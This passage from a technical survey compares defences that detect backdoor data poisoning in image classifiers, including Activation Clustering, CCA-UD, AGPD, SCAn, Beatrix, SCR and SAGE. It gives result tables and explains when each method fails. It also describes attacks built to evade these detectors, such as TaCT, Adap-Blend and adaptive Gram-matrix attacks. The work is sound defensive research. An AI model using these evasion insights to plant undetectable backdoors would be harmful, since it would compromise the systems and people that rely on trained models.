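Chen and colleagues tested only dirty-label attacks. On MNIST, they marked digits with a small pattern and labelled each one as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the latent representations separated poisoned from benign samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. They also added a sticky note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, and added a signature to positive film reviews and labelled them as negative. Accuracy was 100% in both cases. The method needed no clean reference set, but poison made up between 10%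 and 33% of the target class in all the experiments.

### When the split does not follow the poison

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) tested a much wider range in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. They compared Activation Clustering with their own detector, CCA-UD, on MNIST images with a 3 × 3 pixel patch and a false label. For each method, they tried to set a single cut-off that would flag about 5% of benign validation images.

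| Contaminated fraction | Activation Clustering, TPR | Activation Clustering, AUROC | CCA-UD, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 0.563 | 90.8% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.757 | 99.9% |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 0.997 | 100% |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0.997 | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0% | 0.998 | 100% |
| 55% | 0% | 0.001 | 100% |

The FPR in the target class was zero for Activation Clustering in every row and about 5% for CCA-UD.

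Activation Clustering fails at the top of the table because k-means splits a class wherever that most reduces the squared distances within clusters. Cutting off a poisoned group reduces the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)d², where ε is the contaminated fraction and d is the distance between the poisoned and benign means. Poison adds this same quantity to the variance in Spectral Signatures. Cutting the class through the middle along some unrelated direction reduces the average by (2/π)σ², or about 0.64σ², if the class is normally distributed with variance σ² in that direction. With σ = 1, cutting off the poison gives the larger reduction only if d exceeds about 3.7 at 5% contamination and 8 at 1%. At smaller distances, dividing the benign samples reduces the average more.

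The failures at the bottom of the table have a different cause. At 35.9% contamination, k-means separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), but the poisoned cluster was too large to count as suspicious. A higher cut-off would fix this row but would also flag more clean classes. Once poison makes up half the class, no cut-off helps, because a clean class also splits evenly. Beyond half, the size rule flags the benign samples instead, so the AUROC falls to almost zero. This reversal did not occur on traffic signs with 55% contamination, where the AUROC was still 0.869.

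Exclusionary reclassification does not depend directly on size, but it can also fail here. If the defender removes the benign half of the class, the new network trains on no genuine examples of that class. It will probably misclassify the removed samples, so both halves will look like poison.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, published results that fit this pattern. They first ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in which poison made up about half of a single target class. Activation Clustering had a TPR of 0% against all ten. They then kept the overall poisoning rate at 10% but spread the poison over five target classes, so that it made up about 17% of each. The average TPR rose to 86.9%, with an FPR of 0.22%. Either set of results alone could mislead a reader about how often the method works.

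#### Natural subgroups and unequal classes

A benign class can also split unevenly because it contains natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. When they added poison, clustering still separated it from the benign digits with about 99.9% accuracy. They suggest this is because the network had to distinguish 7s, 8s and 9s from the digits the poison came from, but not from one another.

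Without poison, the same merged class split 70 to 30, and so did the ordinary class of 4s. The default rule that Tamang uses flags any cluster holding up to 35% of its class, so it would discard 30% of the benign samples in both classes. His two false alarms on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, with about 3% of all images flagged, may have a similar cause.

The silhouette score can raise false alarms too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained triggered ones. The scores overlapped heavily, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. These backdoors arose in networks trained without poisoning, so training may have done less to separate the triggered images from the clean ones than it would have in an attack.

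Class imbalance also affects detection. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) shrank nine of the ten MNIST classes and relabelled marked images from those nine as the tenth. When the tenth class was twice the size of the others, Activation Clustering had a TPR of 61.8% and an FPR of 10.4%. When it was 200 times the size, both were 0.1%. Medical and industrial datasets are often unbalanced, so results on standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not predict performance on those datasets well.

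### CCA-UD

In CCA-UD, Guo and colleagues change both steps of the procedure by determining the number of clusters from the data and then judging each cluster by its effect on the network instead of its size.

The defender first reduces the representations in a class to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then finds dense regions by drawing a circle of fixed radius, here 0.8, around each point. If a circle contains at least 20 points, including the one at its centre, those points form a cluster, and overlapping dense circles merge into larger clusters. DBSCAN can find one cluster, two or many, even if their sizes are very different. CCA-UD flags as poison the few points that belong to no cluster.

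To judge a cluster, the defender returns to the full feature space and computes its centroid, the average representation r of its members. This step requires a clean reference set with samples from every class. Let c be the average representation of the reference samples that belong to the class under inspection. The deviation is

β = r − c.

The defender adds β to the representation h of each reference sample from the other classes, sets any negative coordinates to zero, and passes the result, max(0, h + β), through the rest of the network. If the network now assigns at least a certain share of these samples to the class under inspection, the defender treats the cluster as poison. The experiments used low cut-offs for this share, 2% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on face recognition.

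In a clean-label attack, the poisoned cluster contains ordinary bird images with a trigger added. Subtracting the average bird should leave a β that consists mainly of the trigger's contribution, which the network has learned to treat as strong evidence for "bird". For a benign cluster of birds, β should contain only minor within-class variation and have little effect on an aeroplane. In a dirty-label attack, β also contains the difference between the source and target classes, but Guo and colleagues expect the trigger to dominate. The test can therefore accept several benign clusters and flag several poisoned ones.

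They averaged results over a range of contamination rates and counted only attacks with a success rate above 90%. They measured the false positive rate on the benign samples in the target class.

| Dataset | Attack | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dirty-label, small patch | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST | Dirty-label, brightness ramp across the image | 97.5% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Clean-label, small patch | 96.6% | 5.0% |
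| Traffic signs, 16 classes | Dirty-label, wave pattern | 96.5% | 5.8% |
| Clothing, 10 classes | Clean-label, brightness ramp | 100% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirty-label patch, source-specific patch and image warping, averaged | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Faces of 12 people | Dirty-label, larger patch | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The face images are a useful test of false alarms because benign images of one person formed several distinct clusters. The centroid test did not flag these clusters. The test also worked when three triggers targeted three different people, with a true positive rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.6%.

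When poison is rare, an FPR of 5% means that most flagged images are benign. At 2.5% contamination on MNIST, about 154 of the roughly 6,150 images in the target class are poisoned. At its average rates, CCA-UD would catch about 140 of them but would also flag about 300 benign images in that class and 2,700 in the other nine, so fewer than one in twenty flagged images would be poisoned.

Guo and colleagues did not test CCA-UD against an attacker who knows how it works. There is also reason to expect false alarms that their datasets may not reveal. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that an ordinary feature of a class, such as a tennis ball, can make a network assign other images to that class, just as a trigger does. If benign images with such a feature form their own cluster, the centroid test could flag it, because the test measures a feature's effect on the network and not whether an attacker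 added it.

### AGPD

Yuan and colleagues suggest that poisoned and benign samples of the target class may end up close together in feature space. They reason that because the original images differ greatly, the network must map them to that region in different ways, and that this difference should show in the gradients. They call their method activation gradient based poisoned sample detection (AGPD).

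For a sample with label y, the defender calculates how much a small change in each activation at a chosen layer would change the network's raw score for class y. In a convolutional layer, each channel has an activation at every position in the image, so AGPD averages these values over positions to get one number per channel. The resulting vector is the activation gradient, and AGPD uses only its direction.

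#### Measuring the dispersion of a class

AGPD needs at least one clean reference sample for each class. It measures the angle between the reference sample's gradient and the gradient of every training sample in the class, then finds the training sample at the largest angle. Call the reference sample 0 and this farthest sample F. For each of the n samples in the class, let cos(i, 0) and cos(i, F) be the cosines of the angles between its gradient and the gradients of these two. The dispersion of the class is

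ρ = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (cos(i, 0) − cos(i, F))² ].

If all the gradients point in nearly the same direction, both cosines are close to 1 for every sample and ρ is close to 0. If all benign gradients point in one direction and all poisoned gradients point in another at right angles to it, each benign sample has cosines of 1 and 0, each poisoned sample has cosines of 0 and 1, and every squared difference is 1. Then ρ is 1 whatever the contaminated fraction, so the measure can work when poison is rare and when it is the majority. However, a single benign sample at right angles to the rest would also give a ρ of 1. AGPD can reduce this sensitivity by averaging over several of the farthest samples.

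The defender standardises ρ across classes by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of the typical deviation from it. AGPD uses the layer at which some class stands out most, and treats a class as a target if its standardised value is at least e², about 7.4. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so there may be no normal classes to compare with. For that case, Yuan and colleagues use a fixed cut-off of ρ = 0.3, which they support with the values they observed in the same attacks.

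#### Separating the two groups

Within a target class, AGPD gives each sample a closeness score:

s(i) = (1 − cos(i, F)) / [(1 − cos(i, F)) + (1 − cos(i, 0))].

The score is 0 for a sample whose gradient points the same way as F's, and 1 for one whose gradient matches the clean reference. AGPD removes samples that score below 0.05, finds the farthest sample among those left, and repeats until the class is empty. It then finds the stage at which the distribution of scores changed least from one round to the next. By that point, it should have removed most of the poisoned samples and few benign ones. AGPD flags every sample it had removed up to then.

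Yuan and colleagues used ten clean samples per class. Most of their attacks poisoned 10% of the data with false labels, while the clean-label attacks poisoned 5%. Their triggers included patches, blended images, faint waves, warping and patterns that differ from image to image.

| Dataset | Classes | Attacks | Average TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12 | 96.7% | 0.17% |
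| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 8 | 99.9% | 0.14% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 5 | 93.8% | 0.20% |
| Textures | 47 | 5 | 99.6% | 1.43% |
| Subset of ImageNet | 200 | 3 | 98.2% | 0.35% |

The results on Tiny ImageNet are striking because, with 200 equal classes and 10% poisoning, poisoned samples make up about 95% of the target class. A rule that treats the smaller group as poisoned would have discarded the benign samples. AGPD instead uses a clean sample to identify the benign group. For many of the attacks on CIFAR-10, one clean sample per class was enough for a TPR above 90%, and larger reference sets mainly reduced the FPR.

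Some results are less favourable. With a different network on CIFAR-10, the FPR rose to 6.9% against a simple patch and 8.2% against Adap-Blend, an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress latent separability. With the main network, the TPR against the patch was 90.1%, so about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images remained. Retraining on the filtered data still reduced the ASR from 93.8% to 1.4%. Against Input-Aware, which uses a different trigger for each image, the ASR after filtering was 9.7%.

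To check whether gradients separate poisoned from benign samples better than activations do, Yuan and colleagues calculated silhouette scores using the true division between the two groups. They compared the highest score from any layer for each feature type, and gradients scored higher for all eight attacks. For the patch attack, the score was 0.529 with activations and 0.664 with gradients, but for Input-Aware the scores were nearly equal, at 0.457 and 0.466.

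They also tested an attacker who knows about AGPD and tries to keep the gradients of the target class close together by blending a faint trigger into correctly labelled images. At one trigger strength, the ASR was 88.3% and standard AGPD flagged nothing. Changing AGPD to average over the 200 farthest samples raised the TPR to nearly 100%, with an FPR of 0.9%. For a fainter trigger with an ASR of 51.2%, the same change raised the TPR from zero to 99.5%, but the FPR was 11%. The attacker did not know about this change, so the tests do not show how the modified AGPD would perform against someone who did.

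### Combining clustering with spectral scores

Tamang combined Spectral Signatures, which ranks samples but doesn't identify the target class, with Activation Clustering, which flags a group of samples but doesn't rank them. He replaced each sample's spectral score with its percentile rank within its class, a number from 0 to 1. He then reduced the representations to ten dimensions with principal component analysis, split each class in two with k-means, and flagged the smaller cluster if it held at most 35% of the class. A sample's final score is the average of its percentile rank and its flag, which is 1 if the sample is in a flagged cluster and 0 otherwise. The method needs no clean reference set.

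He tested it on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel chest X-rays that show either pneumonia or a normal chest. The attack stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square near the bottom right corner of images and gave them a false label. He poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set and repeated every configuration with five random seeds, for 40 runs. The backdoor worked at every non-zero rate, with an average attack success rate of at least 91.7%.

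| Dataset and poisoning rate | Contaminated fraction | Spectral AUROC | Highest AUROC the ranks allow | Clustering TPR | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
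| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% | 0.545 |

The fourth column follows from the use of percentile ranks. Suppose the spectral scores rank every poisoned sample above every benign sample in the target class. The poisoned samples' ranks then average 1 − ε/2, where ε is the contaminated fraction of that class. Ranks in every other class run evenly from 0 to 1, so a poisoned sample outranks, on average, only a share 1 − ε/2 of the benign samples there. The AUROC therefore falls as the contaminated fraction increases, even if the detector makes no mistakes within the target class.

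On the X-rays, the measured spectral AUROC almost equals this limit, so the scores ordered the target class nearly perfectly, although the AUROC didn't show this because each class was ranked separately. Separate ranking also explains why only 31% of the 235 highest-scoring X-rays in one run were poisoned, since the top of the list had to include the same proportion of each class. The fused score does better mainly because the clustering flag lifts the target class above the other. Tamang does not claim that fusion improves on clustering alone, which already found at least 99.5% of the poison. Clustering flagged no benign X-rays in the unpoisoned control or in any of the five runs at 10%.

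He also tried flagging only samples that clustering flags and that rank in the top 10% of their class. In the run with 235 poisoned X-rays, this reduced the TPR from 100% to 61.7%, because the rule could flag at most 145 of the 1,449 images in the target class. The FPR stayed at zero. Another option is to flag any sample that either method flags, as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) does for federated learning. This cannot lower the TPR, but it combines the false positives of both methods.

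Neither rule would have helped on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images, yet clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs. Half of the target class was poison, so a correct split would have left both clusters above the 35% limit. Tamang did not inspect the clusters, so k-means may have separated the two groups correctly before the size rule discarded the result.

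He does not explain why the spectral scores fail at the same time. They probably fail because they measure distance from the class average, which stops distinguishing poisoned samples from benign ones as contamination approaches one half. Both methods rely on poisoned samples being the minority, so they fail together when that isn't true, and averaging their outputs adds no protection.

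## Experiments that measure departures from benign variation

A defender with a few trusted samples does not have to assume that poison is the minority in a class. AGPD, for example, can use one clean sample per class to tell the benign group from the poisoned one. Other methods use clean samples to estimate how benign samples vary, then look for groups of samples that depart from this variation.

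### SCAn

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) began their work on SCAn with an attack that measured how far an ordinary trigger dominates a network's response. They added a small box to 200 traffic signs from one class and gave them all the same false label. The trained network then gave that label to 54.6% of signs with the box across all classes, and to 98.7% of images that combined the box with random content, so it had learned to respond to the box almost regardless of what surrounded it.

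To weaken this effect, Tang and colleagues designed the targeted contamination attack (TaCT), which adds cover samples that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels and come from classes the attacker is not targeting. The network must then respond to the trigger only when it appears with content from the source class. With 2% poisoned samples and 1% cover samples, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of images from other classes. When they plotted the target class along its two directions of greatest variance, the poisoned and benign samples overlapped.

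SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyser, looks for poison that overlaps in this way. It treats the representation of a sample in class c as a sum of two parts:

r = μ_c + e.

Here μ_c is the class identity, which all benign samples in the class share, and e is the sample's own variation. SCAn assumes that e has the same covariance S in every class. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation covers pose, lighting and expression. People smile in similar ways, so photographs of everyone can help estimate how photographs of one person should vary. SCAn estimates S from a clean reference set.

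For each class, SCAn then compares two explanations, one with a single identity and one with two. To fit two identities, it divides the samples into two groups at random, estimates an identity for each group, moves every sample to the nearer identity and repeats until the groups stop changing. It measures distances relative to S, so a gap counts for more in a direction in which benign samples vary little. If μ is the single identity and μⱼ is the identity of a sample's group, the statistic is the sum over the class of

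(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ).

SCAn computes a likelihood-ratio statistic for each class, which grows as two identities fit the class better than one. Two identities nearly always fit somewhat better, so SCAn compares each class's statistic with those of the other classes. It subtracts the median, divides by a measure of typical deviation and flags classes whose result exceeds e², the cut-off that AGPD later used.

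If the identities are the averages of their groups, the sum is nε(1 − ε)D², where n is the number of samples in the class, ε is the contaminated fraction and D is the distance between the two identities relative to S. Apart from the factor n, this is the same expression that governs Spectral Signatures and k-means. In effect, SCAn runs k-means with two clusters after whitening the data with a clean covariance, and like k-means it is weak against rare poison. But the expression is the same for ε and 1 − ε, so SCAn can still detect a class in which most samples are poisoned, though the defender then needs clean samples to tell which group is benign.

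Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on 1,376 networks trained on traffic signs and 320 trained on CIFAR-10, all poisoned with TaCT. At a cut-off that caught 95% of the target classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10, while Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% and 21.1%. Neither method flagged any clean class at that cut-off when the triggers were ordinary.

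Pooling variation across classes lets SCAn work when each class is small. SCAn found the target class in MegaFace, which has about 4 million photographs of 648,000 people, or roughly six per person. The assumption that classes share the same variation fit less well for people with both baby and adult photographs, whose classes scored higher than other clean classes but still well below the poisoned ones.

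### Differences beyond the average

SCAn can separate two groups only if their averages differ. Two later methods look for other differences.

In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) start with a case in which poisoned and benign representations overlap heavily. In three examples from networks trained on traffic signs, a support vector machine classifier separated the two groups with only 68–77% accuracy, even when trained on labels showing which samples were poisoned. They argue that the groups nevertheless lie in different linear subspaces. For example, if the benign samples lie along a horizontal line and the poisoned samples along a vertical one, with both groups centred on the crossing point, the groups have the same average but vary in different directions.

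PiDAn weights the samples in each class so that the weighted samples align as closely as possible after projection. Samples from the same subspace tend to get similar weights, so the weights in a poisoned class should form two groups. A likelihood-ratio test then flags the class, and clustering picks out the poisoned samples. On traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues report finding more than 90% of target classes and 95% of poisoned samples. These figures don't include benign samples flagged by mistake.

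Beatrix, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, uses correlations between activations. Its main target is Input-Aware, the attack that gives each image its own trigger. A convolutional layer has n channels, each with an activation at every position in the image. If the matrix v has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ.

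Each entry of a Gram matrix is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels' activations. Suppose two channels each fire once per image with strength 1, at the same position in benign images and at different positions in poisoned ones. Suppose also that these positions vary from image to image, so that each channel's average activation at each position is the same in both groups. A test that compares these averages would find no difference, but the Gram matrix entry for the two channels is 1 for every benign image and 0 for every poisoned one.

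Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which emphasise strong activations by raising all activations to a power p before multiplying and then taking the p-th root of the result. For each entry, the defender finds the median across clean samples of the class and the median distance from it, and treats values within ten of those distances of the median as normal. A sample's score is its average excess beyond these ranges, as a proportion of the nearest limit. To identify the target class, Beatrix splits each class by these scores and compares the two parts with a test that does not assume normal distributions.

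Ma and colleagues used Input-Aware, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, to train 43 traffic-sign networks, one for each possible target class. With 30 clean images per class as references for detection, Beatrix found 41 of the 43 target classes and wrongly flagged six clean ones, while SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged 41. This large gap is specific to triggers that vary. When every image had the same trigger, the two methods performed almost equally, with F1 scores of 96.8% and 96.2%. (F1 combines the share of target classes found and the share of flags that are correct.)

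One proposed reason for SCAn's failure is its assumption that representations follow a normal distribution. Statistical tests rejected normality for about 60% of the features tested. However, such tests can reject normality even when the departure is too small to matter, so this is weaker evidence than the detection results.

Ma and colleagues also built an attack against Beatrix by training the network to give poisoned images Gram matrices close to those of the target class. On CIFAR-10, a moderate version of the attack had a success rate of 94.6%, and the network still classified 89.8% of clean images correctly. Beatrix caught 83.3% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 51.7% at a rate of 1%. A stronger version reduced detection to 14.0% at the 1% false positive rate, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%. The attack requires control of the training, which someone who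 only contributes data does not have.

### SCR

SCAn and Beatrix compare each sample with statistics for a whole class. Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), a method from Yang and colleagues, instead estimates a separate benign baseline for each sample.

#### Reconstructing each sample

The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and computes the representation h of each sample. Let h₁ to h_K be the representations of K clean reference samples with the same label. SCR chooses weights a₁ to a_K that minimise

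‖h − Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ²,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The reconstruction is therefore a blend of clean samples, and λ discourages the method from relying on only a few of them. The residual is the part the blend cannot reproduce:

r = h − Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ.

For example, in a two-dimensional feature space with references at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and λ = 0, the possible blends are the points on the line segment between the references. A benign sample at (1, 0.1) is closest to the midpoint, (1, 0), so its residual is (0, 0.1). A poisoned sample at (1.5, 3) is closest to (1.5, 0), which gives the references weights of 1/4 and 3/4 and leaves a residual of (0, 3). Other poisoned samples may lie above different points on the segment, but if the trigger pushes them all upwards, their residuals will point the same way.

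Benign samples can also have long residuals. A benign sample at (6, 0.1) lies beyond both references, so the nearest blend is (2, 0) and the residual is (4, 0.1), which is longer than that of the poisoned sample. Such cases should be common because thirty references span at most 29 dimensions, while the layer that Yang and colleagues inspect has thousands. SCR therefore looks for a direction that many residuals share.

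#### Finding a shared shift

For each class, SCR fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the residuals:

(1 − π) N(0, I) + π N(u, I).

One component is fixed with its centre at zero, where the benign residuals should be. The other is centred at u, the shift that poisoned samples may share, and π is the fraction of samples in that component. Both have variance 1 in every direction. The fitting algorithm estimates how likely each sample is to belong to the shifted component, recalculates u and π from those probabilities, and repeats both steps. If a tenth of the residuals in the example were near (0, 3) and the rest near zero, the algorithm would estimate u to be close to (0, 3) and π to be close to a tenth.

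Benign samples can share a shift too, so SCR compares classes before flagging any samples. With d as the dimension of the feature space, the strength of a shift is

U = ‖u‖ / √d.

SCR subtracts the median strength over all classes from each class's strength, then divides by the median distance from that median. It inspects a class further only if the result exceeds 10, and keeps every sample in the other classes.

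In a class that exceeds the cut-off, each sample's score is the length of its residual along the shift:

s = u · r / ‖u‖.

In the example, the poisoned sample scores 3 and both benign samples score 0.1, including the one with the longest residual. Under the mixture model, a sample with a higher s is always more likely to belong to the shifted component.

The references also determine the cut-off for s. SCR reconstructs each reference from the others, scores its residual and calculates the mean and standard deviation of these scores. With 30 references and the default setting, the cut-off is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores of the references and the inspected benign samples followed the same normal distribution, about 1% of those benign samples would exceed the cut-off.

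#### Detection results

The experiments tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with 30 clean references per class. Eight of the attacks use false labels. BadNets adds a patch, Blended blends in another picture, BPP reduces the range of colours, FTrojan alters image frequencies, SSBA hides a different pattern in each image, and WaNet warps the image. The other two in this group are TaCT and Adap-Blend. The remaining four attacks keep the correct labels. SIG adds a wave pattern, LC suppresses the image's ordinary features, COMBAT optimises the trigger against a substitute model, and BAAT uses changes to an attribute of the image as the trigger. Poisoned images made up between 0.1% and 5% of each dataset.

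Yang and colleagues ran every detector ten times on each attack and averaged the results. Their baselines include Confusion Training and SAM-Beatrix. Confusion Training also trains the network on deliberately mislabelled clean samples, so that it fits benign data poorly but still fits the poison. SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a network trained with a procedure that amplifies backdoor activations.

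| Detector | CIFAR-10, TPR / FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR / FPR | Tiny ImageNet, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| SPECTRE | 85.95% / 3.09% | 65.58% / 0.59% | 66.13% / 0.29% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17% / 5.01% | 68.82% / 5.05% | 77.82% / 5.04% |
| Beatrix | 81.17% / 3.88% | 37.40% / 3.73% | 53.73% / 10.55% |
| Confusion Training | 80.27% / 2.84% | 61.95% / 1.31% | 87.00% / 1.23% |
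| PSBD | 74.07% / 19.94% | 54.76% / 2.46% | 53.02% / 4.08% |
| AGPD | 71.19% / 4.08% | 43.32% / 0.18% | 63.93% / 15.77% |
| FLARE | 41.25% / 10.25% | 52.69% / 1.08% | 33.26% / 0.25% |
| SCAn | 39.99% / 0.00% | 65.91% / 0.00% | 65.73% / 0.00% |

SCR's true positive rate was at least 98.2% against every attack, while every other method fell below 80% against at least one attack on each dataset. SPECTRE's average rate was far lower than SCR's, even though the testers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples. On unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, SCR flagged no class as suspicious and removed no samples.

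The averages don't show how the baselines fail. SCAn, for example, picked the wrong class or none in 13 of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset. In the other 17, it caught at least 90% of the poison with an FPR of 0.00%. Six of its seven failures on CIFAR-10 were at 1% poisoning, which is consistent with the ε(1 − ε) factor. The seventh was on TaCT, the attack SCAn was built to detect. Tang and colleagues had reliably detected TaCT on CIFAR-10 in their own tests with the same numbers of poisoned and cover samples, but they used a different network and 1,000 clean images instead of 300. Either change could explain the difference.

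AGPD also did worse in this comparison than in its original evaluation, where its average TPR on CIFAR-10 was 96.7% and most attacks poisoned 10% of the data. Here it missed all the poison from three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The scores therefore depend heavily on the test conditions, and Yang and colleagues chose the conditions for this comparison, which includes their own method.

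SCR's average false positive rate (FPR) of below 2% also understates the harm, because the false positives come only from the classes it inspects. Against BAAT on CIFAR-10, the FPR was 2.44%, or about 1,200 benign images. In the paper's worked example of this attack, only the target class exceeded the class cut-off. If that was typical, SCR flagged about 27% of the 4,500 benign images in the target class, far above the nominal 1%. One likely reason is that SCR fits the shift to the samples it inspects, so they score higher along that shift than the independent references do.

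#### Which parts matter

Five versions of the method, each with one step changed, show how much the steps contribute. Three subtract a simpler baseline instead of the optimised blend, one scores samples by the length of their residuals, and one skips class screening.

| Version | CIFAR-10, TPR / FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR / FPR | Tiny ImageNet, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
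| Subtract the average reference | 90.51% / 0.58% | 77.48% / 0.01% | 44.44% / 0.04% |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest references | 80.08% / 0.37% | 88.36% / 0.01% | 65.56% / 0.04% |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.13% / 0.16% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
| Score by length of residual | 70.23% / 0.72% | 15.97% / 0.02% | 25.48% / 0.03% |
| No class screening | 99.81% / 47.07% | 99.87% / 56.22% | 99.81% / 63.03% |

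Without class screening, SCR would discard around half of the benign data, because the algorithm finds some shift in every class and benign samples score highly along its direction.

With the nearest reference, TPR and FPR are both zero, so the method flagged nothing, probably because no class reached SCR's default screening cut-off of 10. A lower cut-off might have helped the simpler versions, so the table may overstate the advantage of blending.

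The choice of network mattered much less. With four architectures, the average TPR stayed above 98.9% and the average FPR below 2%. Performance fell with very small reference sets, but TPR improved little beyond 30 references per class.

#### After retraining

Yang and colleagues then removed the flagged samples and trained new networks from scratch. The average attack success rate fell to 0.54% on CIFAR-10, 0.08% on CIFAR-100 and 0.12% on Tiny ImageNet. When they instead removed the same number of samples from each class at random, the rates were 93.56%, 66.52% and 59.59%. The drop therefore came from removing the flagged samples, not merely from shrinking the target class.

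Overall accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy of a network trained on the original, unpoisoned data. In the target class, where SCR's false positives are concentrated, accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after removing exactly the poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, target-class accuracy was still slightly higher than with the unpoisoned data, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

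#### Where the results may not apply

SCR assumes a single target class. Its screening step looks for a class that stands out from the median, and in an all-to-all attack every class may have a strong shift. Given the false positive rates above, the defender cannot skip the screening. SCAn, with a clean set of 1% of the training data, began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets.

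The main comparison also includes only attacks with a success rate above 80%. COMBAT, LC and SIG did not reach that level on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so only nine attacks remained there. The threshold ensures that each network has a backdoor to find, but it excludes weaker backdoors that an attacker might accept because they are harder to detect. The attack with a 51.2% success rate that initially escaped AGPD is one example. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade SCR.

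### Starting from known poison

The clean references in SCR describe only benign data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that whoever verifies samples will also find a few poisoned ones, and that these are worth keeping. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with two clean images from each class and two known poisoned images, 22 in all.

SAGE does not train its feature extractor on the suspect data. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together, so the attacker's samples cannot influence the feature space. For each suspect image i, it measures the cosine similarity sim(i, j) to every verified image j and computes

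g(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where gⱼ is 1 for known poison and 0 for clean images, and τ controls how much the most similar images count. The result is a weighted vote between 0 and 1, and SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 9%, so the method flags an image only if it is much closer to the known poison than to the clean examples.

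SAGE worked best against attacks that have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, it found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials.

Backdoors were harder to remove. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label attacks that each poisoned 10% of the target class. SAGE lowered the success rate of Narcissus, which optimises its trigger using outside data, from 91.2% to 13.1%. The other three attacks select the most useful images to poison, and SAGE lowered their success rates from 90–94% to between 27.2% and 46.2%. Activation Clustering lowered Narcissus's success rate further, to 4.3%, but left the other three almost unchanged. FLARE achieved lower success rates than SAGE on all four attacks, but the networks retrained after FLARE classified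 only 46–55% of clean images correctly.

These attacks differ from the twelve used to test SCR, so comparing the two sets of results does not show which method is better. The results suggest that two poisoned samples may not represent the rest. An attacker could exploit this by making the poisoned samples less alike, a possibility that Han and colleagues leave to future work to test.

### What verified samples cost

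SCR's default of 30 references per class amounts to 6,000 images on Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of its training set. MegaFace has about six photographs per person, so most classes would have too few. SCAn avoids the problem by sharing its estimate of variation across classes. Tang and colleagues found that clean samples equal to 0.3% of the training data could be enough, or 150 images for a training set of 50,000. Ma and colleagues found that Beatrix could still identify the target class with eight clean images per class.

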